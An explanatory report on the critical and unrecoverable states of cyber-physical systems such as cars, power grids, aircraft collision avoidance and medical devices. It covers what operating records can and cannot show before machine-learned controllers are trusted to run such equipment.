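# Learning the critical states of cyber-physical systems before an AI controller takes over

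## What are the critical states of a cyber-physical system?

A cyber-physical system is physical equipment whose behaviour computers measure and steer. Power grids, aircraft, chemical plants, drones and modern cars are all examples. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines them as systems whose computational and physical parts together determine their behaviour. A software fault can therefore wreck machinery, and a strong gust can bring down a drone whose software works as designed.

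Engineers increasingly want to use machine-learned controllers to run such equipment. Before they do, they need to know which states the equipment can reach and which of those make failure unavoidable. The critical states are the ones just before failure becomes unavoidable. They are hard to recognise because it can already be too late to prevent a failure while every instrument still shows an acceptable reading.

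### The control loop

Most cyber-physical systems run on the same cycle. A sensor measures a physical quantity such as speed. The controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a brake or a valve, applies the correction to the plant (the equipment under control). Then the sensor measures again. *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* (Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues), a response to a 2024 US government request for ideas on resilience, gives the usual rate as 1 to 500 cycles per second. That is roughly 10 to 100 times faster than the machinery responds. A large tanker, for example, takes minutes to change direction.

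The difference in pace between the controller and the machine usually helps the controller, because a wrong command that lasts one cycle hardly moves a heavy machine before the next cycle corrects it. But a heavy machine also keeps moving after the controller commands it to stop, and this causes unrecoverable states.

### A vehicle and a wall

The **state** of a system is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. IIT Kanpur's lecture handout *state space modeling* adds that the list should be the smallest one that suffices, and that whoever knows it can forget the past. For a car that drives straight at a wall and can brake but not steer, the distance d to the wall and the speed v are enough. Distance alone is not enough, because 38 m is plenty of room to stop at walking pace but too little at high speed.

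An **operating point** is a steady state in which people run the system. For example, a car cruising at 20 m/s on an open road is at an operating point because its engine force balances air resistance. When there is a wall ahead, the only steady state is standing still. A **disturbance** is an outside influence that the controller does not choose, such as a headwind or a wet patch. The **failure set** contains the states that must never occur, which here are all states in which the car touches the wall while moving.

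With a constant braking deceleration a, the car needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

v²/(2a) metres.

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a maximum braking deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. Suppose it is 38 m from a wall at that speed. The brakes work and the road up to the wall is empty, but a crash is already certain. Even under full braking, the car reaches the wall about three seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s.

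The **safe set** contains the states from which at least one controller can keep the system out of the failure set indefinitely. For the car, it is every state with d at or above v²/(2a). *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls this set the viability kernel and explains why forbidding only the failure set is not enough. A controller that only checks whether its next step ends in a collision may reach a state where a collision is unavoidable. If the car's controller acts ten times a second, the car travels 2 m per step at 20 m/s, so it would pass this check at 38 m, 20 m or 6 m.

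A state outside the safe set is **unrecoverable**, though papers use different names for this idea. Robotics papers such as *Inevitable collision states* use that phrase for states from which the robot will eventually collide, whatever path it takes. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses the example of a car speeding towards a curb, and distinguishes "unsafe" states, which people have declared off limits, from "irrecoverable" states, which are not yet unsafe but inevitably lead to unsafe ones. This report uses "unrecoverable" for all of these.

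A lemma in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that outside the largest safe set, no rule for choosing actions can keep the system safe for all time with probability 1. At 38 m, even an excellent controller hits the wall, though more slowly than a poor one would. To prevent the crash, it has to act earlier.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) defines a state as safe only if some control rule keeps the system within its limits against every sequence of disturbances from a stated set. Suppose a wet road cuts the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², so that it needs 50 m to stop. If the engineers include wet roads in their calculation, a car at 45 m is outside the safe set, even though it could stop in time on a dry road. "Unrecoverable" therefore means that no available action is guaranteed to prevent failure, though the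 system may still avoid it by luck. The safe set is also only as reliable as the list of disturbances used to calculate it.

The **margin** is the distance, in a stated unit, from a state to the boundary of the safe set. For the car, it is d − v²/(2a), measured along the road. A **critical state** is inside the safe set but so near the boundary that one wrong action or one credible disturbance can make recovery impossible. At 42 m on a dry road, the margin is 2 m. If the controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car moves 2 m closer and its stopping distance grows by 0.8 m, and the total of 2.8 m exceeds the margin. At 100 m, the same mistake would be harmless.

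Margins can also be measured in other units, depending on which failures concern the engineers. Mertoguno and colleagues, who study controllers that crash and restart under cyberattack, use seconds. The time from the attack to the crash, plus the time to recover, must not exceed the longest loss of control that the machine can tolerate. A car moving at 20 m/s whose controller needs half a second to restart should keep a margin of at least 10 m. They also divide a drone's surroundings into a desired zone, a zone of tolerance and a danger zone. A drone can enter the danger zone and come out again if its controller is working properly, but it may crash there if the controller has been corrupted. The boundary of the safe set therefore depends on the condition of the controller as well as the position of the machine.

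The formula also shows that the unrecoverable region grows with the square of the car's speed. The car needs 10 m to stop at 10 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) works through the same case with a point mass, and notes that for a system without momentum, the unrecoverable states and the obstacles coincide. The unrecoverable region shrinks when a system has more actions available. For example, a robot moving on a flat surface can swerve around a small obstacle. A small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors may be unable to avoid a crash once it enters, even if the rock it will hit is far away. Every state from which it cannot avoid the entrance is then unrecoverable too. One line of algebra gives the boundary for the car and the wall, but most real equipment has no such formula, so engineers have to compute or approximate the safe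 set.

### How grid engineers classify states

Power engineers have classified the states of their systems since the 1960s, largely because of a blackout that spread across the north-eastern United States in November 1965. The blackout changed the industry's idea of security. Balu, Bertram and colleagues recount in *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* that, until then, planners had built grids strong enough to withstand any credible disturbance, and operators mostly checked that enough spare generation was running. The American Electric Power system still worked that way in 1974, when five simultaneous tornadoes took out fourteen high-voltage lines and three major switching stations without interrupting service to customers. Grids with that much slack became too expensive, so operators had to monitor, hour by hour, how much margin they had left.

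*The Adaptive Reliability Control System* (Dy Liacco, 1967) divides power grid operation into three states. In the preventive state, which most people would call normal, all customers receive power at the right frequency and voltage. In an emergency, some component exceeds its emergency rating, voltage or frequency is falling towards a dangerous level, or generators are losing step with one another. In the restorative state, some customers have lost supply and the operators are reconnecting them. Each state has a different aim, and cost matters in the preventive state but becomes secondary in an emergency.

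Fink and Carlsen extended the scheme to five states in 1978. *Improving Power System Reliability Using Multifunction Protective Relays*, a white paper by Guzmán from a manufacturer of grid protection equipment, still uses the five-state version as its starting point.

| State | Condition of the grid | What operators try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything is within limits, and would remain so after any single listed contingency | Supply all customers at the lowest cost |
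| Alert | Everything is within limits, but some listed contingency would push the grid beyond them | Rebuild the margin |
| Emergency | Some component, voltage or frequency is outside its limits, but the grid is still in one piece | Relieve the overload and keep customers supplied |
| In extremis | The grid is breaking apart and customers are losing power | Save as much of it as possible |
| Restorative | The collapse has stopped, but part of the demand is without supply | Reconnect generators, lines and customers |

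The single-contingency rule separates the normal state from the alert state. A **contingency** is the sudden loss of a component, such as a line or a generator. The rule is called the "(N-1) criterion" because a grid with N components in service has to survive on any N−1 of them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires European grid operators to ensure that the remaining equipment can stay within its limits after a contingency. Operators list the contingencies in advance. The regulation also requires them to simulate every contingency on the list at least once every 15 minutes and determine which state the grid is in.

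The legal states differ slightly from those of Fink and Carlsen. A blackout state replaces "in extremis" and begins when an operator's area has lost more than half of its demand or has had no voltage for three minutes. The alert state has several triggers, including a contingency whose effects the available countermeasures could not contain. Another is a drop of more than 20% in reserve capacity that lasts longer than 30 minutes and that the operator cannot compensate for.

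A grid in the alert state is critical in exactly the same sense as the car at 42 m, because the lights are on and no line is overloaded, but one credible event is enough to change that. The other terms match less closely. An emergency is not necessarily unrecoverable, since operators can often bring the grid back by redirecting power or disconnecting some customers. Whether an emergency state belongs to the safe set depends on what engineers count as failure. If they count any voltage beyond its limit, the grid has already failed. If failure means a blackout, many emergency states are still safe, and the five-state scheme has no label for the point at which they stop being safe.

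Whether a grid counts as secure also depends on which contingencies are on the list. In 1992, Balu and colleagues called security, as the industry uses the term, a sometimes misleading label that rests on an arbitrary classification. A grid is secure if it withstands every listed contingency, however likely an unlisted one may be, and insecure if it fails a single check, however unlikely that event. They preferred to consider the level of risk at a given moment. Their objection seems right, and it also applies to any safe set that engineers compute against a fixed list of disturbances. Still, operators can apply a yes-or-no rule every 15 minutes with the data they have, and it is less clear that they could do the same with a probability of collapse.

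IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021) separates static limits, such as the heat a line can bear or the permitted voltage range, from dynamic limits, which concern stability. A grid can be within all its static limits and its generators can still fall out of step with each other after a short circuit. The car's position at 38 m is likewise acceptable, and only its motion makes its state unsafe.

Part of a system's state can be discrete, such as its mode of operation. Mertoguno and colleagues describe a ship whose engineers have divided its operation into three modes: steaming, in port and maintenance. Each mode has its own list of allowed commands. The ship may not drop anchor while steaming or go faster than 5 knots in port, and the controller's software can be rewritten only in maintenance mode. The example is an illustration, not a report from a particular vessel, but it shows how knowledge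 of critical states can save computation. Engineers work out the effect of dropping anchor at speed once and build the result into the list, so the system doesn't have to calculate it each time the command arrives.

### What a learned controller changes

Engineers write the rule that a conventional controller uses to choose actions. A simple cruise control sets the throttle from the speed error, its running total and its rate of change, with one adjustable number for each. More elaborate designs use an explicit model of the vehicle to predict a few seconds ahead. A **learned controller** gets its rule from machine learning. The rule is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

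Many learned controllers come from **reinforcement learning**, a form of trial and error. At each step the controller observes the state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the controller's network to increase the total reward over time. Designers normally discount later rewards, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ a little below 1. They choose the reward but don't specify the right action at each step, so the network's behaviour depends on what yields the most reward in the simulator or on the real machine. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) point out in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that this method needs no explicit model of the plant, which is much of its appeal when the physics is hard to model.

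Suppose the reward in the car example favours a short trip that ends at rest just in front of the wall, and heavily penalises a crash. The quickest such trip keeps full speed until braking is only just sufficient, then brakes as hard as possible. A perfectly trained controller would therefore drive along the edge of the safe set with no margin. This works if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² every time, but the car hits the wall if they deliver only 4.9 m/s². To train a controller to respect a limit, designers have to know where the limit is.

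An engineer can look at the three numbers in a cruise control and say how it will respond across its whole range. With a neural network, the engineer can calculate the response to one state at a time, but can't tell from the numbers inside how it will respond across all of them. Yusuf and Gaaloul compared conventional and learned controllers for eight systems, including a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. The diagrams of the learned versions had on average 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections. These counts probably understate the difference, because they cover only the wiring around the network, and the network itself is the hardest part to inspect.

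Human operators also avoid some dangerous states by habit, without a written rule. An experienced driver who starts to brake 100 m from a wall may never have been 42 m from one at 20 m/s. A learned controller has no such habit unless training happened to produce one, and it will enter an unusual region of the state space if that earns more reward. Operators' records are of limited help because they contain the least data on the dangerous states. Bagchi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Guardians*, a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, expect data on failures to remain scarce for the foreseeable future, and data on catastrophic failures to be "barely available if at all". Mertoguno and colleagues also know of no practical way to establish that training has covered every case that matters.

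A human operator may also be too slow. Steering and braking need responses within milliseconds, as Bagchi and colleagues note. If a person takes one second to notice a mistake and reach for the brake, a controller running at 100 cycles per second makes a hundred decisions in that time and the car travels 20 m. From 42 m, that is far too late. Dy Liacco described the same difficulty in grids in 1967, writing that the need for speed and correctness "practically rule out manual action". He proposed automation, which grids already used widely in the form of relays that disconnect a faulty line before any operator could. But an engineer had chosen each relay's setting and knew what it protected. Nobody has made that choice for a learned controller, so the knowledge an operator would have applied on the spot has to be worked out beforehand, in a form a computer can check.

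## Why not simulate the consequences of each action at run time?

A computer could also simulate each action just before the controller takes it and block the action if the simulation ended in the failure set. Engineers would then not need a stored map of the critical states. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how long one simulation takes and how long the controller has to decide.

### The time budget

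A controller that runs at 1 to 500 cycles per second has from one second down to 2 milliseconds for each decision. But European rules give grid operators 15 minutes for each round of contingency checks.

A detailed grid simulation is slow because it models how the generators, their regulators and the protective relays behave in the seconds after a fault. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) describes a study of the French grid that tested 1,980 contingencies at 9,870 operating points. The almost 20 million simulations took 23 hours on 10,000 processor cores, or about 42 seconds of computing each. Adding processors lets more simulations run at once, but each one still takes about as long, which is too slow for a one-second cycle.

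The number of cases is the other difficulty. A grid with 5,000 branches (lines and transformers) has 5,000 possible single outages, but the number of pairs is

5,000 × 4,999 / 2 ≈ 12.5 million.

At an optimistic 10 seconds per simulation, one processor needs about four years to simulate the loss of every pair of branches. An operator who wanted the answer within 15 minutes would need about 139,000 processors. Simulating the roughly 20.8 billion ways to lose three branches at once would take one processor 6,600 years. These figures cover a single operating point and a single action, so a controller that chooses among 100 actions would have to repeat the calculation 100 times.

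Operators can't ignore pairs of outages, because multiple outages have caused many blackouts. In *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks*, Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues (2025) simulated all single outages and all pairs of outages on a test grid with 118 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect). For each case they recalculated the best use of the remaining generators and checked whether small oscillations would die out, which took about 30 seconds. The 57,122 cases, counting each pair in both orders, took five hours on 384 cores. In almost 10% of them the grid became unstable, split into islands or had no workable solution. Doubling the number of cores nearly halves the computing time, so finishing in 15 minutes would take nearly 7,700 cores, for a grid far smaller than a national one.

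Looking further ahead multiplies the cases again. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion different sequences of ten steps.

### Doing the slow work beforehand

The alternative is to run the slow calculations before the controller goes into service and store the result in a form that a computer can consult quickly. Doing this work in advance is affordable. Sabot and colleagues estimate that a risk study of a large grid with 12,000 contingencies would take around 60,000 core-hours, or about €18,000 of rented computing.

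Engineers can store the result in several forms. A lookup table gives the best action, or a score for every action, for each state. An explicit control law is a formula that turns the state into an action, such as "brake fully once the distance to the wall falls to v²/(2a) plus 5 m". A **surrogate** is a fast approximation fitted to the results of a slow simulator, and it can replace the simulator at run time. A **value function** gives the best total reward still attainable from each state. A controller with a value function needs to look only one step ahead, because the next state's value already includes all later rewards.

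Aviation has tried both approaches to collision avoidance. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which simulates at run time with a very simple model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the paths come too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough separation.

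By one estimate, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But each projection covers only one possible future. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed instructions from air traffic control that contradicted TCAS. Katz and colleagues list TCAS's dependence on its own assumptions among the causes.

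The successor, ACAS X, takes many possible futures into account, and its developers do that work in advance. They divide an encounter between two aircraft into discrete states. For the version that advises pilots to climb or descend, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. A probability model then describes what may follow each action, including random accelerations by the other aircraft and random delays by the pilot. A collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one. The score Q of an action a in a state s is

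Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward (here mostly penalties), P is the probability that s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, using the scores at each time step to compute the scores one step earlier. This avoids listing the billions of possible sequences.

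In flight, the computer looks up the scores and selects the action with the highest score. Because the sensors are imprecise, it averages each action's scores over several likely states, weighting each state by its probability.

The scores also contain information about unrecoverable states, which in a simplified example from Katz and colleagues did not have to be marked by hand. In a region just before the collision, the best action is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent could still prevent the collision.

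### What a stored answer costs

The first problem with a lookup table is its size. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises left and right turns, and its horizontal table has seven variables. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 left 120 million states and over 2 GB, still too much for certified aircraft computers. An extra variable with 40 possible values would make the table 40 times as large. A full table for a power grid would be impossible to store, since 5,000 branches that can each be in or out of service already give 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

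Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores. It recommended a different action from the table in 2% of the states, but it was 50 times slower. Speed matters because the system has one second to evaluate hundreds of inputs when there are up to 30 other aircraft. Replacing the network with 45 small ones made it as fast as the table. In simulation, the first set of small networks led to 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Changes to the training lowered the rate to 1.45, practically the same as the table's, although the advice reversed direction slightly more often.

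These averages don't show where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the table called for no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70% of those where it called for a turn. Some of the disagreements are probably harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one. But a wrong advisory can also send an aircraft towards the other aircraft, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out. The tables call for a turn in only a minority of states, so a network can have a good average and still do badly on them.

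One remedy is a "safety net", which keeps the original table entries for the states where the network is unreliable. According to Boniol and colleagues, this raises the storage per table from 0.5 MB to at least 65 MB, while the original table takes 944 MB. They propose a binary decision diagram instead, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the state in which identical parts are stored once. It takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and gives exactly the same advice as the original, so approximation error is avoidable here, at least for a single intruder. However, the diagrams omit the scores that ACAS Xu needs to combine its advice when several aircraft are close. The networks keep these scores, and they have also become a standard test case for methods that prove properties of neural networks.

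Stored answers can also go out of date. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating changes and tests. Installing a new table is easy, but someone has to compute and validate it first, and drones that climb less steeply than airliners need their own tables. A grid changes far more often, because every line that goes out for maintenance can move the boundary of the safe set. Mertoguno and colleagues warn that every model has a limited region of operation, and that practitioners often ignore this limit. Outside that region, a lookup table or a surrogate still returns an answer, which may be wrong without any sign of error. Answers can also be wrong within the region if the preparation was incomplete. Sabot and colleagues note that a model trained on a first batch of simulations can't predict an unsafe zone that the batch missed.

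### Where simulation at run time works

A simulation at run time can start from the plant's present condition, including any recent line failures. It can also be very fast if the question is simple enough. A computer can check whether a grid would settle within its limits after an outage by solving the equations for the new steady state and skipping the motion in between. Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian*, report that an optimised program takes 2.35 ms per outage on one core for a grid with 2,869 buses, or about nine seconds for all 3,804 single outages. With 80 cores, the full set takes half a second. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) reports 6.76 ms per outage for 9,241 buses. Replacing the equations with linear approximations is faster still,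 and *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) reports more than a million cases per second for grids of several thousand buses.

The table uses these times to estimate the total for the 12.5 million pairs, assuming that each pair takes as long as a measured case. The times come from different machines, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

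| What the computer calculates | Grid | Time per case | 12.5 million cases in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady state, linear approximation | Several thousand buses | About 0.001 ms | 12.5 seconds |
| Steady state, full equations | 2,869 buses | 2.35 ms | 8 hours |
| Steady state, full equations | 9,241 buses | 6.76 ms | 23 hours |
| Best use of generators, small oscillations | 118 buses | About 30 s | 12 years |
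| Motion after the fault | French grid | About 42 s | 17 years |

The four-year estimate is therefore an argument against detailed simulation at run time, but not against models that take little computation. These models, however, are least reliable near the boundary of the safe set. Linear approximations can fail when a grid is under stress, as Hunkemöller and colleagues note, and steady-state calculations don't show whether the generators stay synchronized during the transition to the new state.

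### A one-step check on a small grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a run-time check in Grid2Op, a simulator for training grid controllers. At each step, the controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. The check simulated the next step and, if any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, blocked the action so that the controller did nothing.

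On a 14-bus grid, a controller trained by reinforcement learning survived an average of 164.3 steps without the check and 187.6 with it, over 30 episodes of at most 200 steps under normal conditions. When Malik forced a line out of service, the check raised survival from about 50 steps to 158, though the peak load still averaged 14% above the limit. On a much larger grid, the controller reached the 200-step maximum with or without the check, so the test couldn't show a gain in survival.

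With the check in place, a controller that chose its actions at random survived only 102.1 steps. It would have survived all 200 if the check had kept the grid inside the safe set. Simulating one step detects an action that overloads a line immediately, but misses an overload that builds up over several steps. It also misses an action that leaves the grid with no good next move, just as a one-step check lets the car drive on at 38 m from the wall. Malik suggests simulating several steps, and adds that a real grid would need a fast and reliable surrogate or a cautious approximation for the check.

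### Combining the two

Stored answers suit systems with few variables, stable physics and little time to decide, such as two aircraft on a collision course. Simulation at run time suits systems whose configuration keeps changing, if the model takes little compute and the consequences appear soon, as with the steady-state limits of a power grid. Neither approach is well suited to grid stability after a fault, because it involves thousands of variables and simulations that take a lot of compute.

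For such systems, preparation can at least reduce the number of simulations. Tran, Muknahallipatna and colleagues (2025), in *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening*, trained a model on the most dangerous tenth of a sample of simulated outages. Given the present operating point, the model generates a single outage that is likely to bring the grid close to voltage collapse. On a 14-bus grid, most of the outages it generated were the worst or second-worst possible. The largest grid they tested had 118 buses. However, screening can miss some of the risk. Sabot and colleagues used a quick stability formula to skip cases that looked safe on a 73-bus grid, which almost halved the computing time but missed 4% of the total risk. A looser setting made the study 3.5 times as fast but missed 16.6%.

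A controller can also simulate one step and compare the result with a stored boundary. If accelerating would take the car 42 m from the wall past the boundary v²/(2a), the computer rejects the action and brakes. One step is enough because the boundary accounts for what happens afterwards. If engineers know only part of the safe set, a predictive safety filter can simulate a longer escape route that ends inside that part.

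## What do operating records reveal about critical states, and what do they miss?

To calculate a boundary such as v²/(2a), engineers need to know how the plant behaves, such as how hard a car can brake. They can usually get this information most easily from the plant's own records. Many plants have a historian, a database that logs sensor readings and actuator commands, often once a second. From these logs, engineers can work out when the controller changes its behaviour, which readings are related and how the plant responds to commands. But the logs cover only the states the plant has visited, and a well-run plant avoids the critical ones.

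### Operating modes and the switches between them

Many controllers follow different rules at different times. An artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, delivers a slow trickle for most of the day and a larger dose at meals. A **hybrid automaton** describes such a system as a set of modes. Each mode has equations for how the system's quantities change, and each switch between modes has a condition that triggers it.

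Lamrani (2020), in *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reconstructed hybrid automata from the logs of a commercial artificial pancreas, the Medtronic MiniMed 670G. The logs covered 60 people over three months and contained glucose readings, the carbohydrates users entered at meals, and the insulin delivered.

The program first slides two adjacent 20-minute windows along the log and measures how much their contents differ. A peak in the difference marks a possible switch. It then groups similar switches, with at least ten examples required per group. To find the condition for a switch, it compares the readings one and two time steps earlier. In one group of seven switches that Lamrani prints, glucose ranged from 84 to 169 mg/dl, but the carbohydrate entry had always jumped from zero to at least 2.66. The meal entry, not the glucose level, therefore triggered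 the switch. Finally, the program fits equations to the data within each mode.

Lamrani tried automata with two to seven modes. The best had two, and on five test days it reproduced the insulin rate with a typical error of 0.00008 units per hour. In a comparison with the device's documentation, the reconstructed model matched only the first part of the logs. Lamrani attributes this to the device retuning itself as it runs. This function is missing from the documents for the US regulator, but Lamrani found it in one of the manufacturer's patents. Logs can thus reveal behaviour that the specification leaves out.

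Engineers can use the reconstructed automaton to check safety by calculating its reachable set, every state the system can get to from given starting states. In *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta compare this set with the one from the manufacturer's model. They call the device safe if the reconstructed set covers the manufacturer's and stays clear of the failure set, and unsafe if it overlaps the failure set by more than the method's error. Otherwise the result is uncertain, and if the reconstructed set misses part of the manufacturer's, more logs are needed.

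For one patient, the set learned from the logs almost matched the manufacturer's set. But the method assumes noise-free data, and the logs did not include insulin concentrations, so these came from a simulator. The "safe" verdict also seems too generous, because covering the manufacturer's set guards against missing a documented mode, but an undocumented mode that occurred only nine times would appear in neither set.

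### Relations that hold in normal operation

Some readings constrain each other. When a pump is off, the flow behind it should be zero. A tank's level should rise at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. If such a relation fails, a sensor or a component is probably faulty, or someone is manipulating it. Checking these relations matters for critical states because a margin calculated from a false reading is also false.

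Researchers often test such relations on SWaT, a small but working water-treatment plant in Singapore with 24 sensors and 27 actuators. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (2019), Feng, Palleti and colleagues used an 11-day log with one record per second. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the operators staged 36 types of attack during the other four. Their program turned each record into yes-or-no statements, such as "this pump is on" or "this level is below the point where the valve switches". It then searched five normal days for rules of the form "whenever X is true, Y is true" that had no exceptions and applied often enough not to be a coincidence. Feng and colleagues used the other two normal days to limit false alarms.

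The plant's engineers had written 38 rules by hand. The program found 5,805 with a strict limit on false alarms and 17,737 with a looser one. The larger set detected 33 of the 36 attack types, compared with 18 for the engineers' rules. It also raised false alarms in only 0.12% of normal seconds (less than two minutes a day), compared with 0.51% (about seven minutes) for the engineers' rules. The test was lenient, since an attack type counted as detected if alarms were more frequent during it than in normal operation. When Feng and colleagues required alarms to be five times as frequent, the larger set detected 31 types and the engineers' rules detected 15.

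A smaller set of rules detects far fewer attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) extracted only pump-and-flow relations and tank balances from the SWaT log. Five relations detected 12 of 35 attacks, and nine detected 20. Such checks can miss attacks on parts of the plant without flow meters. The chemical sensors were also of little use for training a detector, because their readings had drifted by 18 standard deviations between records.

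A language model can now write the relations. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a description of a simulated city water network and tools to test its proposals on a year of normal data. The model produced a detector in about three minutes. On average, this detector raised the alarm in 87% of the hours under attack, compared with 35% for the best of six conventional detectors at a similar share of false alarms. The results were much worse when the model had to write relations without seeing any data.

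None of these relations measures the margin, though. A tank that is one centimetre from overflowing still obeys its mass balance.

### Fitted models of the dynamics

To estimate a margin, engineers need a model that predicts the next state from the present state and the action. They can fit one to the logs. Schmidt, Plambeck and colleagues (2024), in *Flowcean*, demonstrate the procedure on a simulated water tank whose level x follows

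dx/dt = (bV − a√x)/A,

where V is the inflow signal, A is the tank's area, and a and b are constants. They recorded 250 samples at intervals of 0.1 seconds and cut them into overlapping groups of three. The program learns to predict the third level in each group from the third inflow and the two earlier samples. It trains on 80% of the groups and uses the rest as a test.

With the values Schmidt and colleagues chose, the tank's level stays between about 1 and 1.9. The test data come from the same range, so a good score doesn't show how well a model predicts the level of a nearly full tank. One of the model types they offer, a regression tree, predicts by averaging recorded values, so it can't predict a level higher than the highest one in the log and would never predict an overflow.

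Lamrani's model of a patient's glucose had a related fault. It omitted the body's defence against low blood sugar, so its predictions were too low for the first seven hours of a test. The error was on the cautious side but occurred in the range where glucose becomes dangerous.

A fitted model can still give useful warnings. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied an underwater vehicle that buries power cables for offshore wind farms. A guide on the vehicle pushes the cable down but retracts if the force on the cable exceeds a safety limit, and the vehicle may then need an expensive second pass. Using logs from 42 cables, they trained a simple model to predict load peaks up to three minutes ahead. The model rates a random moment before a peak as riskier than a random moment without one 84% of the time.

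### What a clean record proves

The force limit was reached so rarely that Scaramuzza and Tamburri had to predict load peaks instead. Most well-run plants have this problem, and a long record without failures is weaker evidence than one might expect.

Suppose a plant has the same unknown probability p of failing in each of N independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure probability that a clean record still allows is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

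(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. Ten years of hourly records contain 87,600 hours. If none of them includes a failure, the rate can still be as high as 3/87,600 per hour, or about one failure every three years. Recording every second doesn't help, because the number of trials per year grows by the same factor as N. To show that a plant fails at most once in 1,000 years, its operators would need 3,000 years without a failure.

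The real bound is even weaker because neighbouring hours are not independent. A heatwave can strain a power grid for a week, and those 168 hours are closer to one independent trial than to 168.

### A new controller visits different states

The records also describe the plant only under its old controller. Suppose a human driver always starts to brake 100 m from a wall at 20 m/s and decelerates at a steady 2 m/s². When the car has slowed to 10 m/s, it is 25 m from the wall, with a margin of 15 m. A learned controller that brakes at 5 m/s² from 40 m is only 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s and has no margin. The two cars share no state between the start of braking and the stop, so recording more of the driver's trips would not provide data on the states the learned controller passes through. The driver's records also contain no data on how the brakes perform at 5 m/s².

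Training can make this worse. If a model fitted to the driver's trips wrongly predicts that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s², a controller trained on it for speed will start braking at 33 m, which is too late. If the model underestimates the braking instead, the controller only brakes too early. Training for speed therefore favours states where the model is too optimistic.

Schmidt and colleagues distinguish between learning from a fixed log and active learning, in which the learner's decisions affect which data it receives. A learned controller in operation also affects the data it receives, even if it was trained only on fixed logs. Even a modest change to a controller can alter the data. Lamrani's model of an artificial pancreas stopped matching the logs when the device had apparently only retuned itself. The rule of three gives no bound for a new controller, because all N trials tested the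 old one.

### Correlation without experiments

Even within the visited states, a log may not show what an action does. Let x be the deviation from a target and u the controller's correction, and suppose that the next deviation is ax + bu. If the old controller always applies u = −kx, the next deviation is

(a − bk)x.

The log determines a − bk, but not a and b separately. With k = 1, a plant with a = 1 and b = 0.5 and a plant with a = 1.5 and b = 1 produce identical logs, in which the deviation halves at every step. If a new controller makes gentler corrections, with k = 0.2, the deviation still shrinks by 10% per step in the first plant, but in the second it grows by 30% per step until something breaks. To tell the plants apart, someone has to vary u independently of x, which is the purpose of planned tests.

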